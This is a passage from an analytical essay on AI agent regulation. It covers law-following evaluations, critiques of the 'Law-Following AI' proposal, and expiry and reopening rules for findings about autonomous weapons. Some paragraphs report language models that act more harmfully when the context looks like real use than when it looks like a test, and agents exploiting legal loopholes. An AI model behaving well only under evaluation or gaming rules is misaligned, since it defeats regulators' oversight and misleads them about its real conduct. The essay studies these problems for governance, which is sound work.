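*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to a licence for AI agents, systems that carry out computer-based tasks on their own. It argues that agents in high-stakes roles should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for tell them to. Before taking up such a role, an agent would have to reach a minimum score in an evaluation of how well it follows the law. The government could bar an agent that lacked a passing score from the role without having to prove it incapable of lawful conduct.

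O'Keefe and colleagues make this proposal most firmly for government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, which weakens the deterrent effect of liability. The researchers are uncertain about applying it to private companies, because a full approval regime could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty. A lighter option is to require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

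They do not demand perfect obedience, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts. They also accept that testing could slow the government's adoption of AI, and call this perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. That delay is part of B in the error-cost formula. They are optimistic that good design can keep the delay short, but leave the design to future work.

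Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal side of the proposal workable but doubts that tests can verify compliance, because an agent might comply only while it is being evaluated. In one study of 25 language models, five were measurably more willing to produce harmful output when the context suggested real use than when it suggested a test. If an agent behaves this way, even a large number of test trials won't give a reliable estimate of its failure rate in real use.

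Hernandez Delgado also describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help with violating IHL. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them. But the violations were blatant, so the results reveal little about the borderline cases that lawyers argue over. Another problem is that an agent that follows only the letter of the law may exploit loopholes. To follow the spirit instead, it has to judge what a law is for, which brings back many of the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

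A system could also pass a test that measures the wrong thing. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, a concept that courts cannot straightforwardly apply to an AI system.

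Other critics worry about too much obedience. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the concern that automatic compliance resembles perfect enforcement, so rarely enforced rules could have effects that legislators never intended. Some participants feared that imposing legal duties on agents would deflect attention from the developers. The report also considers autonomous weapons, which could endanger the troops who rely on them if they are overcautious and refuse to attack lawful targets. A regulator therefore has to set a minimum level of usefulness here too. The report suggests that design rules fit best where restrictions on use cannot ensure that a state complies with international humanitarian law.

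### Expiry dates and reopened findings

A finding about a learned system can go out of date because the system changes or because people find better ways to use it. For this reason, Zając (2022), in *Beyond Deadlock*, prefers renewable moratoria of several years to permanent bans on most of the controversial uses of autonomous weapons, including attacks on people and learning during combat. Nobody can know whether engineers will solve the harder problems of compliance, so a permanent ban could give up real benefits. But Zając also rejects permitting these uses before anyone has demonstrated compliance.

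An expiry date limits the harm a wrongful ban can do. Wrongful permission is harder to correct, since a regulator can't bring back the dead or easily recover weapons that have already spread. A temporary ban therefore needs less proof than a permanent one.

If nobody acts by the expiry date, the default determines who bears the burden of proof. If a ban lapses automatically, the burden returns to the regulator, and an untested weapon could enter service because a review was slow. If the ban continues until the developer brings new evidence, the burden stays with the developer. A licence, by contrast, should lapse unless its holder renews the proof.

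Some changes should trigger a review before the finding's expiry date. Hernandez Delgado recommends retesting an agent whenever its autonomy, tools or operating environment changes. The regulator should also reopen a finding of incapacity when elicitation improves. OpenAI nearly tripled one model's score on a set of games by switching on two settings, without changing the model, so a finding that relied on the earlier score would have been obsolete at once. To make reopening practical, the regulator should record which methods the testers used and how often each method finds abilities known to exist.

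Reopening a finding can also strengthen it. Suppose a failed search has raised a weapon's probability of incapacity to 56%. A year later, testers try a new method with 95% power. If it finds a permitted configuration that passes fresh trials, the regulator should lift the ban. If it also fails, for reasons independent of the first failure, the probability of incapacity rises to 96%.

Developers could abuse the right to reopen a finding by reapplying until they pass by chance. A drone that fails in just over 1% of encounters should not get a licence, but in 14 attempts it has about an even chance of completing 299 clean trials at least once. A developer that reapplies should have to show what has changed since the last attempt, or the regulator should count the old trials together with the new ones.
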